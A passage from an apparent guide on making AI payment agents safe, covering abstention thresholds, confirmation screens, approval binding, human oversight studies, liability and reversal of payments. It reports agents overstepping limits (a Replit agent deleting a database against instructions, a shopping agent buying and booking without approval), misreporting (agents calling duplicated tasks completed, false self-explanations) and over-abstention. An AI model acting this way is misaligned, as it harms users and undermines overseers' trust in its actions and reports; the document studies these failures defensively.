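Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over all invoices, including those the agent stops, while a company cares about the payments that go through. Some methods limit the share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. If that limit is 1% and the agent acts on only a tenth of cases, up to 10% of its actions could be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees (2026)* instead aims to control the error rate among accepted answers, which is the right target for payments.

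Consistent errors limit what any of these methods can achieve. If some wrong payments score as high as the highest-scoring correct ones, no cut-off can separate them. If the required error rate is lower than the rate in that top-scoring group, a method can meet it only by stopping every payment.

### When a payment should go to a person

How much doubt justifies a referral depends on what an error costs. Let p be the chance that the payment is wrong, L the loss the company would fail to recover, d the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays c and still loses p(1 − d)L on the errors the reviewer misses. A review is worthwhile when

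pL > c + p(1 − d)L, which simplifies to p × d × L > c

Suppose the company never recovers 30% of a misdirected €18,400 payment, so the loss L is €5,520. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors and a review costs €12, the threshold for p, the probability of error, is 12 ÷ (0.8 × 5,520), or about 0.27%. The agent should pay without a review only if it is at least 99.73% likely to be right. On the scale Kalai and colleagues use, this is equivalent to a penalty of about 367 points for a wrong answer. The highest penalty they tested was 9.

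The threshold falls as the amount rises. Under the same assumptions, it is 2.7% for an invoice of €1,840 and 27% for one of €184. A single confidence cut-off for all payments would therefore send too many small invoices for review and too few large ones.

In the example, 40 of the 9,693 payments that reach this layer are wrong, or 0.41%, which is already above the threshold. With no signal, the rule would send every typical invoice to a reviewer, which would cost about €116,000 a month and save about €177,000. So a score is useful here mainly for showing which payments are safe enough to leave unreviewed. Reviewing 485 payments a day would also probably lower the catch rate, which would raise the threshold.

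### Checking a score at 0.27%

Researchers rarely test confidence scores at this level. Many models give their confidence in multiples of five, so a score can be 95% or 100% but nothing in between. Xuan and colleagues measured calibration in the usual way, by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence. The top band runs from 90% to 100%, so it would group payments that have a 0.2% chance of error with others that have a 9% chance. AUROC summarises the whole ranking, so it doesn't give an error rate for the payments ranked safest either.

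A company can run the test itself, but it needs many labelled cases, meaning past payments that someone has carefully checked. Suppose it wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.27% of the payments a score clears are wrong. If a random sample of cleared payments contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size. The company would need about 1,100 cases with no errors, or about 1,750 with one.

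A sample will often contain errors even when the score is good. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,100 cases has a two-in-three chance of containing at least one error. Measuring a rate near 0.27% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,400 cases, which is more than the number of payments the company makes in a month. Each separate band of scores needs its own sample, and a new model or prompt requires new samples. At €12 a check, 1,100 cases cost €13,200, which is affordable for a company this size but too expensive to repeat at every software update.

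### What to do instead of paying

An agent can stop without handing over the case. Lin and colleagues argue that decisions during a task should depend on whether acting differently now would change the outcome. This favours the step that could settle the doubt with the least effort.

If a record could resolve the uncertainty, the agent should fetch it. An old purchase order or the address on the invoice might distinguish the two Northfields in a second or two. If only the user knows, the agent should ask one question that offers the real alternatives, such as "Is this invoice from Northfield Paper or Northfield Packaging?", because the answer to a vague "Shall I continue?" would not identify the supplier. The agent then records the answer in the provenance log as a value from the user.

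The software should refer a case to a person when the records conflict or the clerk lacks the authority to decide. It should refuse when no answer could make the payment proper, for example because the invoice has already been paid. After one question or extra lookup, it should rerun the earlier checks and, if the doubt remains, hold the case for a person, as with a rejected payment.

The message should put the doubt where it belongs. "I am 92% confident in this payment" gives the clerk nothing to check. A better message would be:

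> The correct supplier is uncertain because the invoice names Northfield Paper, but the selected record is Northfield Packaging (S-1077). The amount and invoice number match the invoice. Which supplier should receive the payment?

Code should fill in these values from the log, because a model asked to explain its uncertainty might generate a false reason. Clerks might not read such messages carefully, but that is a separate problem.

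### The cost of stopping too often

An agent that never pays makes no wrong payments, so a low error rate alone doesn't show that an agent works well. In Moon's experiment, one model with the "I abstain" line declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, although it had the right answer to about a third of them. Telling an agent to "stop if unsure" could have a similar effect on payments. If the agent in the example stopped a tenth of the correct payments, staff would have about 965 extra reviews a month, costing €11,600, and suppliers would wait for money they were owed. A company should therefore track the false-block rate as well as the errors caught.

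The worked example assumes that code compares the supplier IDs from several runs and refers any payment on which they disagree. Most of the 40 remaining mix-ups are consistent errors, so the code refers only 10 of them, along with 2% of the correct payments, or 193. About one in twenty of the referred payments is wrong, far above the threshold, so these reviews save much more than they cost. The example counts all ten mix-ups as stopped, as it did for the verifier, though a reviewer who catches 80% would release two of them.

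The other 30 mix-ups, worth €552,000, are now among the 9,490 payments on which every run agreed. Those payments have an error rate of 0.32%, still slightly above the threshold, so on these figures a person should check them too.

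## Asking the user to confirm

The fifth layer asks the user to approve the transaction before it runs. In the example, 30 of the 9,490 payments that reach it would go to the wrong supplier.

None of the earlier layers can check for what the user wanted but never wrote down. If the customer in Visa's shopping test never mentions the games console, an order for a television that doesn't work with it will match every record. The customer could spot the problem, as long as the approval screen mentioned compatibility.

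Confirmation only works if the user sees the transaction that will really run and knows enough to tell whether it is correct. Someone who asked for the Northfield Paper payment can judge it, but a manager who approves 400 payments at the end of the day probably can't. The user also needs enough time to check each transaction, and few enough requests to keep checking them carefully.

### Showing the real transaction

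Suppose the agent has drafted a payment to Northfield Packaging, and the model writes the request for approval itself:

> Ready to pay Northfield Paper €18,400.00 for invoice NP-2291. Shall I go ahead?

The model's summary repeats the name from the clerk's instruction, but the call the model drafted specifies S-1077. Because the summary hides the error, the clerk sees what she asked for and approves the call. A summary written by the model can be false, like any of its other outputs.

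Ordinary code can build the screen from the call and the records instead (the account digits are invented):

```
You asked:        "pay the Northfield Paper invoice"
Invoice NP-2291:  from Northfield Paper, 18,400.00 EUR
Payment to:       Northfield Packaging (S-1077), account ending 5513

The invoice names Northfield Paper.
This payment would go to Northfield Packaging.

[Pay Northfield Packaging]   [Stop]
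```

A confirmation screen has to be understandable as well as accurate. A screen that showed only `supplier_id = S-1077` would be correct but useless to most clerks. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the screen's content matters. They had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, such as sending a file to an auditor. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions.

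| Screen | Wrong actions approved | Right actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action, states in one sentence what the action would do given the earlier steps, and links that sentence to the evidence. It doesn't label the action as a violation. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for that difference runs from 19.7 points fewer wrong approvals to 3.8 points more. On errors that depended on a chain of several steps, the log and the organised screen each led to 7 wrong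 approvals out of 30.

In these scenarios an attacker had misled the agent, but the reviewer's task is the same when the agent errs on its own. Even with the best confirmation screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the wrong actions, though they had only a dozen decisions to make.

The user needs a short statement of the transaction's effect, even if the display also shows everything the agent did. In the first of three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when the display listed each step with a running commentary. The full log should be one click away for a clerk who wants to know, for example, why the agent chose a particular supplier.

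### Tying the approval to the payment

An approval is worth little if the transaction can change afterwards. This can happen without an attacker, for example if the bank rejects an approved payment and the agent retries with a different supplier or amount under the old approval.

Since 2019, EU payment rules have required banks to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must show the customer both details and generate an authentication code that is valid only for them. If either changes, the code stops working and the customer has to approve again. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees. Banks may skip this procedure on some payment channels reserved for businesses, so an accounts department should ask whether its channel uses it.

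The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google designed for purchases by AI agents, extends the idea from the payment to the goods. Its main device is the mandate, which Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes as a cryptographically signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to do. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works like this:

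1. The shop signs a description of the order and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the firms that handle the money. Each contains a hash of the signed order, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the order changes.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the order to the user and collects the user's signature. The specification requires this screen to run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
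4. The firm that holds the user's card details verifies the payment mandate before it releases a payment credential. The shop checks that the hash matches its own order.
5. Each side returns a signed receipt.

AP2 also has a mode for when the user is away. The user signs "open" mandates that set limits, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs the final order. The firms that receive the order check it against the limits. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, which stops it from using one approval to buy several televisions. But the user never sees the final order, so any requirement the user forgot to state as a limit goes unchecked.

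According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, this version dates from 28 April 2026, when Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of trading and shopping agents, found no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026.

A company can get the same protection for supplier payments with a small piece of code in the payment tool:

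```
on approval:
    look up the supplier's account number
    store supplier, account, amount, currency and invoice
    mark the approval as unused, with an expiry time

on payment:
    look up the account number again
    if any field differs, or the approval is used or expired:
        ask again
    otherwise mark the approval as used and pay
```

The stored approval must include the account number, even though the agent never writes it. Otherwise, if someone edited the supplier file between approval and payment, the money would go to an account the clerk never saw.

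Neither a signature nor a hash makes the approved payment correct. If the clerk approves a payment to the wrong firm, Northfield Packaging, the code will still protect that payment.

### How well people check

Psychologists had studied this problem for decades before language models existed. They call it automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. In a widely cited 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Telling clerks to be careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

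Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call a related effect "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines it as accepting an AI's answers uncritically in place of one's own reasoning. In their experiments, participants answered questions and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants were right about 46% of the time without the chatbot, 71% when it gave the right answer and 31% when it gave a wrong one. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, quoting Ars Technica, gives a lower overall figure of 73.2%, across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials.

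Bad advice left people worse off than no advice, which suggests asking the user before showing the agent's answer. For a doubtful invoice, the screen could display the document and ask "Who sent this?", with both Northfields listed and neither preselected. If the clerk's choice differs from the agent's, the payment stops. This takes a little longer than clicking a button, and nobody seems to have tested it on payments, but the clerk can't answer the question without looking at the invoice.

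A user's confidence does not show that they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects but felt highly confident, because they had run generic checks that could not have exposed them. A clerk who checks that the amount is right and the supplier exists is also relying on generic checks.

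The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the coding agent now sends most risky actions to a model-based classifier instead of asking the user. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect clerk in the example would approve the 99.7% of payments that are correct. Measuring attention requires planting errors. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

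The classifier let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those, so adding the testers would have caught about 5% of what the classifier missed. A confirmation step behind a good verifier may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than its overall catch rate suggests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a clerk who would have to explain a missing €18,400. Shell commands are also harder to read than a payee's name. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

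### Where confirmation has caught errors

People do much better when they get few prompts about things they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. About two-thirds refused a $25 airport lounge pass, and about as many refused $12 travel insurance. The group spent roughly eight seconds on each prompt.

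This figure may understate how well the participants judged. An unrequested action isn't always unwelcome, and 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, presumably because they thought it useful. But more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so the participants had plenty of reason to stay alert, whereas the clerk in the example would see one wrong payment in 316.

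Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Plans may also be wrong more often, or depend more on the user's taste, but users can at least compare a plan with what they intended.

A small case reported by Mint resembles the Northfield mix-up. Shalini Dinesh had a Meta agent organise her son's birthday party. The agent merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. Dinesh, who knew both children, caught the error when she went through the short guest list.

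### The bikini that needed no approval

A confirmation step can also fail because the transaction goes through without the user's approval. Mint reports that Annica Benning returned a swimsuit and asked a shopping agent made by the startup Instinct to suggest alternatives from the same site. The agent sent her a link to approve its selection. Benning says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order.

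Benning's explanation is that the agent sends an approval link for credit card purchases, but this one used store credit. The report doesn't include an explanation from Instinct. If Benning is right, the approval step was tied to credit card payments rather than to all purchases.

The same agent had booked her a restaurant table without asking, for an evening when she had other plans that it had access to. The booking was free, but the restaurant charged $50 a head for not turning up, a fee it agreed to waive. Even if the approval rule had covered every kind of payment, it would have missed this booking, because no payment was due when the agent made it.

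The rule should therefore cover every action that creates an obligation or uses up something of value, including spending store credit or loyalty points, starting a free trial that turns into a subscription, and making a booking with a cancellation fee. A developer can list every tool that has such an effect and put the approval check in a single function that all of them must call. A new tool should require approval until someone decides otherwise. For the supplier payments, applying a credit note would need the same check as a bank transfer, because it could be set against the wrong supplier's account.

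### What to confirm, batch or exempt

Asking the user to confirm every transaction takes a lot of time and probably makes each check less careful. In the example, 9,490 payments a month is about 475 per working day. At the 33 seconds each that volunteers took with Hossain's best screen, a clerk would spend nearly four and a half hours a day approving them. She would more likely speed up. If her catch rate fell to the 5% that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts, she would find one or two of the month's 30 wrong payments.

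Users also find ways to avoid frequent prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A payment system shouldn't offer that button for new payees or changed accounts.

Rules that users write in advance didn't solve the problem in Yan's study. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about everything. The groups didn't see the same set of prompts, and some people joined the rules group without random assignment, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that writing rules doesn't make people more vigilant. Categories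 as broad as "spending money" are also poor guides to risk, since they cover both a monthly rent payment and a first payment to an unknown firm.

A company can sort its transactions by what could be wrong with them and whether it could undo the damage:

| Treatment | Transactions |
|---|---|
| Confirm one by one | First payment to a supplier; changed bank details; payee's name differs from the invoice; unusual amount; a value the agent inferred and no record supplied |
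| Approve in a batch | Routine invoices that pass every check, with a total for each supplier and the largest changes from last month at the top |
| Exempt | Searches and drafts; fixed payments to a known payee within limits that a person has approved |

The entry on inferred values comes from one of Anthropic's incidents, in which a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Claude Code's tiers follow a similar logic to the table. They exempt actions that only read data and edits that version control can reverse, but a bank transfer is neither.

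Confirming a batch of payments is a safeguard only if the user can find an error in it. A payment of the wrong amount to Northfield Packaging, on line 214 of an alphabetical list, will look normal unless the list also shows that the company usually bills €900 a month.

The timing of a question also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found that people who discover an error at the end of a long task go back through the history, locate the mistake, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. Their model places checks where they minimise the total expected time for confirming and repairing. In a test with 48 people, checks along the way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. An agent preparing thirty payments from one supplier's statement should therefore ask the user to confirm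 the supplier first.

For the worked example, assume that code requests individual confirmation whenever the name on the invoice differs from the name in the supplier record. This rule was too crude for blocking payments, but it is acceptable for deciding when to ask a question. Say it selects 630 payments a month, all 30 mix-ups and 600 correct payments. That is about 32 a day, which would take the clerk about 17 minutes. Once she has confirmed a trading name, the software can store it and stop asking, but a second person should approve each stored name. Otherwise a single careless click would permanently link Northfield Paper's invoices to Northfield Packaging.

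Published catch rates range from about 5% to 76%, depending on the test, and none was measured on supplier payments. The example assumes the clerk catches half of the mix-ups and wrongly stops 5% of the correct payments she sees. She therefore stops 15 wrong payments and delays 30 correct ones. The other 15 mix-ups, worth €276,000, are among the 9,445 payments the bank executes that month.

### What confirming does to liability

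Approving a transaction can change who pays for an error. In the United States, the main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, from the law firm Proskauer, explains that UETA generally attributes the actions of an "electronic agent" to the person who uses it. If an agent invents a ticker symbol and buys shares in the wrong company, UETA would generally treat the user as the buyer.

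Section 10(2) makes an exception that lets an individual undo the effect of an "error made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", in the wording of Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. The exception applies only if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it.

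Lawyers disagree about how far section 10 reaches. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read it as allowing customers to reverse purchases that their own shopping agent got wrong, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. Proskauer writes only that the section may be relevant to misunderstood prompts and hallucinations.

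The wording favours the narrower view. It covers a person who makes a mistake while using someone else's software, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a retailer's site. Benning made no such mistake. The official comment, reproduced in *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*, also supports this view, because its example of a safeguard is a confirmation screen that repeats the information the individual originally approved.

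A defender of the broad reading could reply that the agent belongs to the company that supplies it, so a customer who gives it a vague instruction is dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The wording also varies by state. The *Maine Revised Statutes* have "of a person" instead of "of another person", which might include the user's own agent. Nevada's *NRS 719.270* omits "by the individual", which might include errors the agent makes when it deals with a shop's software. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the law is largely untested.

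Both sides of this dispute advise providers to let users review a purchase before it becomes final. Section 10(2) overrides any contract term that puts all the risk on the customer, so a disclaimer can't replace the review step. Stern and Greenwood add that a customer who doesn't correct an error when given the chance has arguably adopted the transaction.

The law therefore gives providers an incentive to have a confirmation screen, but only a weak one to make sure it works, because a prompt that users click through may protect the provider almost as well as one they read. In principle, though, if the model wrote the screen and named the wrong payee, the user could argue that it gave them no real opportunity to catch the error. A stored copy of what the user saw would help settle that dispute, and AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as such evidence.

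Responsibility is less open to dispute between a customer and a bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), also by a law firm, considers it largely settled that users who give an agent their credentials are responsible for what it does, unless they had told the bank that they had revoked the agent's authority or the bank broke its own security procedures.

A US company that had paid Northfield Packaging by mistake would probably get no help from section 10(2), which protects individuals. The clerk's approval would be good evidence that the company had authorised the payment, so the company would have to find the error itself and ask for the money back.

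## Checking and reversing after the transaction

When the sixth layer starts, the bank in the example has already executed 9,445 payments, 15 of them to the wrong supplier. This layer has to find those 15 and recover as much of the €276,000 as possible. It also has to catch faults that occurred during execution, such as a payment that the bank rejected or made twice, though the example does not include these.

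### Why the agent's report is not evidence

If the clerk asks whether the Northfield Paper invoice is paid, the agent's answer is model output and can be as false as an invented account number. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave agents tasks on six simulated services, including billing and email, and made some of their requests fail. A program then compared each agent's final report with a ledger of what the services had done. In 90% of the runs where an agent had carried out an action twice, it reported the task as completed. Often the agent had seen no sign of a duplicate, so asking it to think again wouldn't have helped.

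Outsiders can also find it hard to recognise false reports. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Meta's consumer agent Muse sent an employee a message giving his Capital One balance as $2,722.58, although he had never shared a bank account with it. A spokesperson said that many of the messages employees had flagged as mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had made up such balances or taken them from other users.

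An agent's explanation of its own error is not reliable evidence of the cause. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, despite an instruction to make no changes without permission. According to Hindustan Times' *Scary AI incident*, the agent said it had panicked, and Lemkin accused it of lying about what it had done. A model can write "I panicked" whatever the cause was, so a company investigating an error should read the log of commands that the software ran.

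### Reading the payment back from the bank

Ordinary code should fetch the result from the bank and compare it with the approval that the payment tool stored:

```
after each payment:
    fetch the payment from the bank by its reference
    if it is pending:     fetch it again later
    if it is rejected:    mark the invoice unpaid, tell the clerk
    if it is executed:
        compare account, amount, currency and invoice
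        with the stored approval
        if all match:     mark the invoice paid
        otherwise:        alert, hold this supplier's payments

every morning:
    match each line of the bank statement to one approval
    alert on a line with no approval, an approval with no line,
    or two lines for one approval
```

The check after each payment finds a rejection or a wrong amount within minutes. The morning reconciliation also finds payments that check didn't cover, such as one the bank made after the tool's request had timed out. The clerk's screen should show "paid" only when this code has confirmed the payment, never because the agent reports it.

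The code has to read live records. In some of Li's runs, a service carried out a request but its reply was lost. Agents that checked the service's records before resending still created a duplicate 13.4% of the time when those records lagged, compared with 0.8% when they were up to date.

None of this finds the 15 supplier mix-ups. The clerk approved a payment to Northfield Packaging and the bank made it, so the approval, the ledger and the bank statement all agree. The error shows up in the suppliers' monthly statements of account. Northfield Paper's still lists invoice NP-2291 as unpaid, and Northfield Packaging's shows a credit of €18,400 that matches no invoice. Many accounts departments already compare such statements with their own records, and software can do it for every supplier that sends one. If a supplier doesn't, the company may learn of the mistake only when that supplier asks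 for its money.

### When a payment times out

When a payment request times out without a reply, the request may never have reached the bank, it may still be on its way, or the bank may have made the payment and the reply got lost. The payment tool described earlier checks the payment's status with the bank before anyone tries again. That works if only the reply got lost, but not if the request is still on its way.

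An idempotency key removes this danger. It is an identifier sent with a request, and the receiving service executes each key at most once. The table shows the same delayed payment with and without one (the times and the key are invented):

| Time | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The tool sends a payment of €18,400 | The tool sends it with the key K-7731 |
| 10:00:30 | No reply has arrived | No reply has arrived |
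| 10:00:40 | The bank's records show no payment | The bank's records show no payment |
| 10:00:45 | The tool sends a new request, and the bank pays €18,400 | The tool resends the request with K-7731, and the bank pays €18,400 |
| 10:01:30 | The delayed request arrives, and the bank pays another €18,400 | The delayed request arrives, and the bank returns the earlier result for K-7731 |

Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee that an invoice is paid exactly once. When a request goes missing, the network may have lost it or only delayed it, and every check gives the same result in both cases until the delayed request arrives. To be certain that the invoice gets paid if the request was lost, the agent must eventually resend it. But the agent will then also resend a request that is delayed beyond that point, and the supplier will be paid twice. Without a key, the agent can avoid this only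 by knowing the longest possible delay and waiting that long before resending.

In Li's experiments, when only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Li deliberately caused the fault in these runs, so the percentages don't measure how often real payments time out.

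Waiting came close to solving the problem only when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour raised the share of correct runs from 34% to 84%, but lengthened the average run from about three minutes to 50. Agents produced fewer duplicates when they had no checking tool. Without one, they asked a person in 87% of cases, and the duplicate rate was 13%, compared with about 30% for actions that had a checking tool but no key.

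When Li changed every service to accept keys, duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent no key with its first attempt or had made up a new one for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The payment tool should therefore create the key itself, one for each approval, and store it before sending anything. After a timeout, it should resend the stored request unchanged rather than let the agent draft another.

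Idempotency keys don't always prevent duplicate payments. According to *RetryBench* (2026), the guarantee from the payment company Stripe depends on how long it keeps a key and whether the repeated request has the same details. A payment that times out on Friday could therefore go out twice if someone retries it on Monday with an expired key. Software libraries add another risk because many resend failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs, but this fell to 50% when a layer imitating these automatic retries was added. A company should switch off automatic retries for any payment that has no key.

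If the bank accepts no keys, somebody has to decide what to do next. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, built a system that lists every state the outside service could be in and forbids any step that would do harm in any of them. Within those limits, a planning program completed 28 of 37 test cases, and so did each of three simpler controls, including fixed rules. Two language models completed 30 of 58 cases when the planner recommended each next step and 9 when they had to work from the evidence. These results favour having code choose the next step, although the system had a list of all possible delays and outcomes, which a real company lacks. If the bank can't confirm what happened to the request, the invoice should stay marked "unknown" until a person has settled it.

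### Holding payments and paying in stages

A company that keeps approved payments in a queue for a day can cancel any of them during that time without asking anyone for money back. Suppliers commonly allow 30 days for payment, so the delay often costs nothing. Under EU rules, a payer can also schedule a bank payment for a later day and cancel it until the end of the business day before that date.

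The hold is useful only if the payments are checked during it. Code can compare all of the day's payments, about 470 in the example, and look for patterns that aren't visible in any single proposal. Two payments for invoice NP-2291 to different suppliers would stand out, as would €18,400 for a firm that usually bills €900 a month.

Staged payment limits the loss if money goes to the wrong account. For the first payment to a supplier, the tool can send €10 and release the rest after the supplier confirms that the money has arrived. Whoever asks for confirmation must use the contact details on the invoice, because if the tool paid Northfield Packaging by mistake, that company could truthfully confirm that it had received €10. The tool also has to record both parts under one invoice, or its duplicate check will reject the second. Staging takes up the supplier's time, so it suits new payees and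 changed bank details better than routine invoices.

*Cordon* (Dong, 2026) applies the idea of a hold to an agent's whole task. The system separates reversible changes from irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and releases the irreversible actions only after checking the whole task. Dong reports fewer irreversible failures, with a modest increase in delays and requests for approval. Like any hold, the system relies on its final check, which would probably pass a correctly formed, fully approved payment to the wrong Northfield.

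### Undoing a completed transaction

Once the money has gone, the company can only take further steps to correct the result. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this in 1987, called the saga. A saga divides a long process into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction that counteracts it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensations in reverse order. For the Northfield mistake, the pairs might be:

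| Step | Compensation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mark invoice NP-2291 as paid | Mark it as unpaid | Very little, because the company controls the record |
| Pay Northfield Packaging €18,400 | Ask for the money back | The firm may refuse or may have spent it |
| Email a payment notice | Email a correction | Someone may already have acted on the notice |

A compensation, such as a refund, is a new action, so it can fail or time out like any other. If a refund request times out, the agent doesn't know whether it went through, just as with the original payment. A compensation also leaves the original action in the record. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a while.

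Newer systems differ in which component chooses the compensating actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a model write them when it plans the task, while STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them. For payments, a developer should write the compensating action for each tool in advance, since there are only a few tools.

Designers also disagree about whether permission for an action includes permission to compensate for it later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes it if the condition for the action no longer holds, while *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation. Separate authorisation seems better for supplier payments, because an agent that wrongly concludes it has made a mistake could otherwise demand money back from a supplier that was owed it.

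GoEx, an earlier system, made undoing the main safeguard. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it. GoEx therefore runs the action, shows the user the outcome and offers to reverse it. It has two ways of doing so:

- Reversal: The system looks up an opposite action, such as deleting a message it has sent. If nobody has listed one, a language model generates it. For databases and files, the system can first test the pair of actions on a small copy.
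- Versioning: The system keeps the earlier state and restores it on request. For a database, it holds the transaction open until the user commits it. This gives a firm guarantee but slows the database down.

When an action cannot be undone, GoEx limits the damage by restricting the agent's access. If the user's request mentions Slack, the agent receives the login for Slack but not for the bank.

The reversal method is a poor fit for payments. Patil and colleagues accept that a generated undo may fail the first time, after which the system records that it didn't work. One failure is tolerable for a chat message but not for an €18,400 payment. They also give no measurements of how often generated undo actions succeed. Their example of acceptable risk is a pizza delivered to the wrong address, and they suggest that users might not want an agent to deal with their bank at all. Versioning is more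 useful because holding a transaction open does the same job as the payment queue. Versioning also resembles the backups that Replit's chief executive said could restore Lemkin's project in one click, although restoring the company's records would not bring back money that is already in someone else's account.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If the clerk had wrongly confirmed "Northfield Paper" as a trading name of Northfield Packaging, the company could use these links to list every payment that relied on that entry.

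### How long a payment can be reversed

The time limit depends on how the company paid. These are the main limits for cards and for payments in euros under the SEPA schemes, which cover most of Europe:

| Payment | Time limit | What the payer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Card (Visa, Mastercard) | Usually up to 120 days, less for some errors | Fraudulent or duplicate charges, and goods that never arrived or differ from their description |
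| Direct debit, core scheme | 8 weeks, or 13 months if unauthorised | Any debit within 8 weeks, with no reason needed |
| Direct debit, business scheme | No refund once authorised | Only unauthorised or faulty debits |
| Instant transfer | Final within about 10 seconds | The payer's bank can ask for the money back, within 10 business days for a duplicate and 13 months for a wrong account number |

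The customer's right to reverse a transaction matters more than how long they have to use it. A payer can reclaim a core direct debit without the supplier's consent, but usually needs the recipient's agreement to get back a mistaken transfer. Card rules don't normally cover a customer who receives what the agent ordered but wanted something else. They are less clear about purchases the customer never approved. NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* reported in September 2025 that Visa's and Mastercard's policies on such purchases were still developing and might need a test case.

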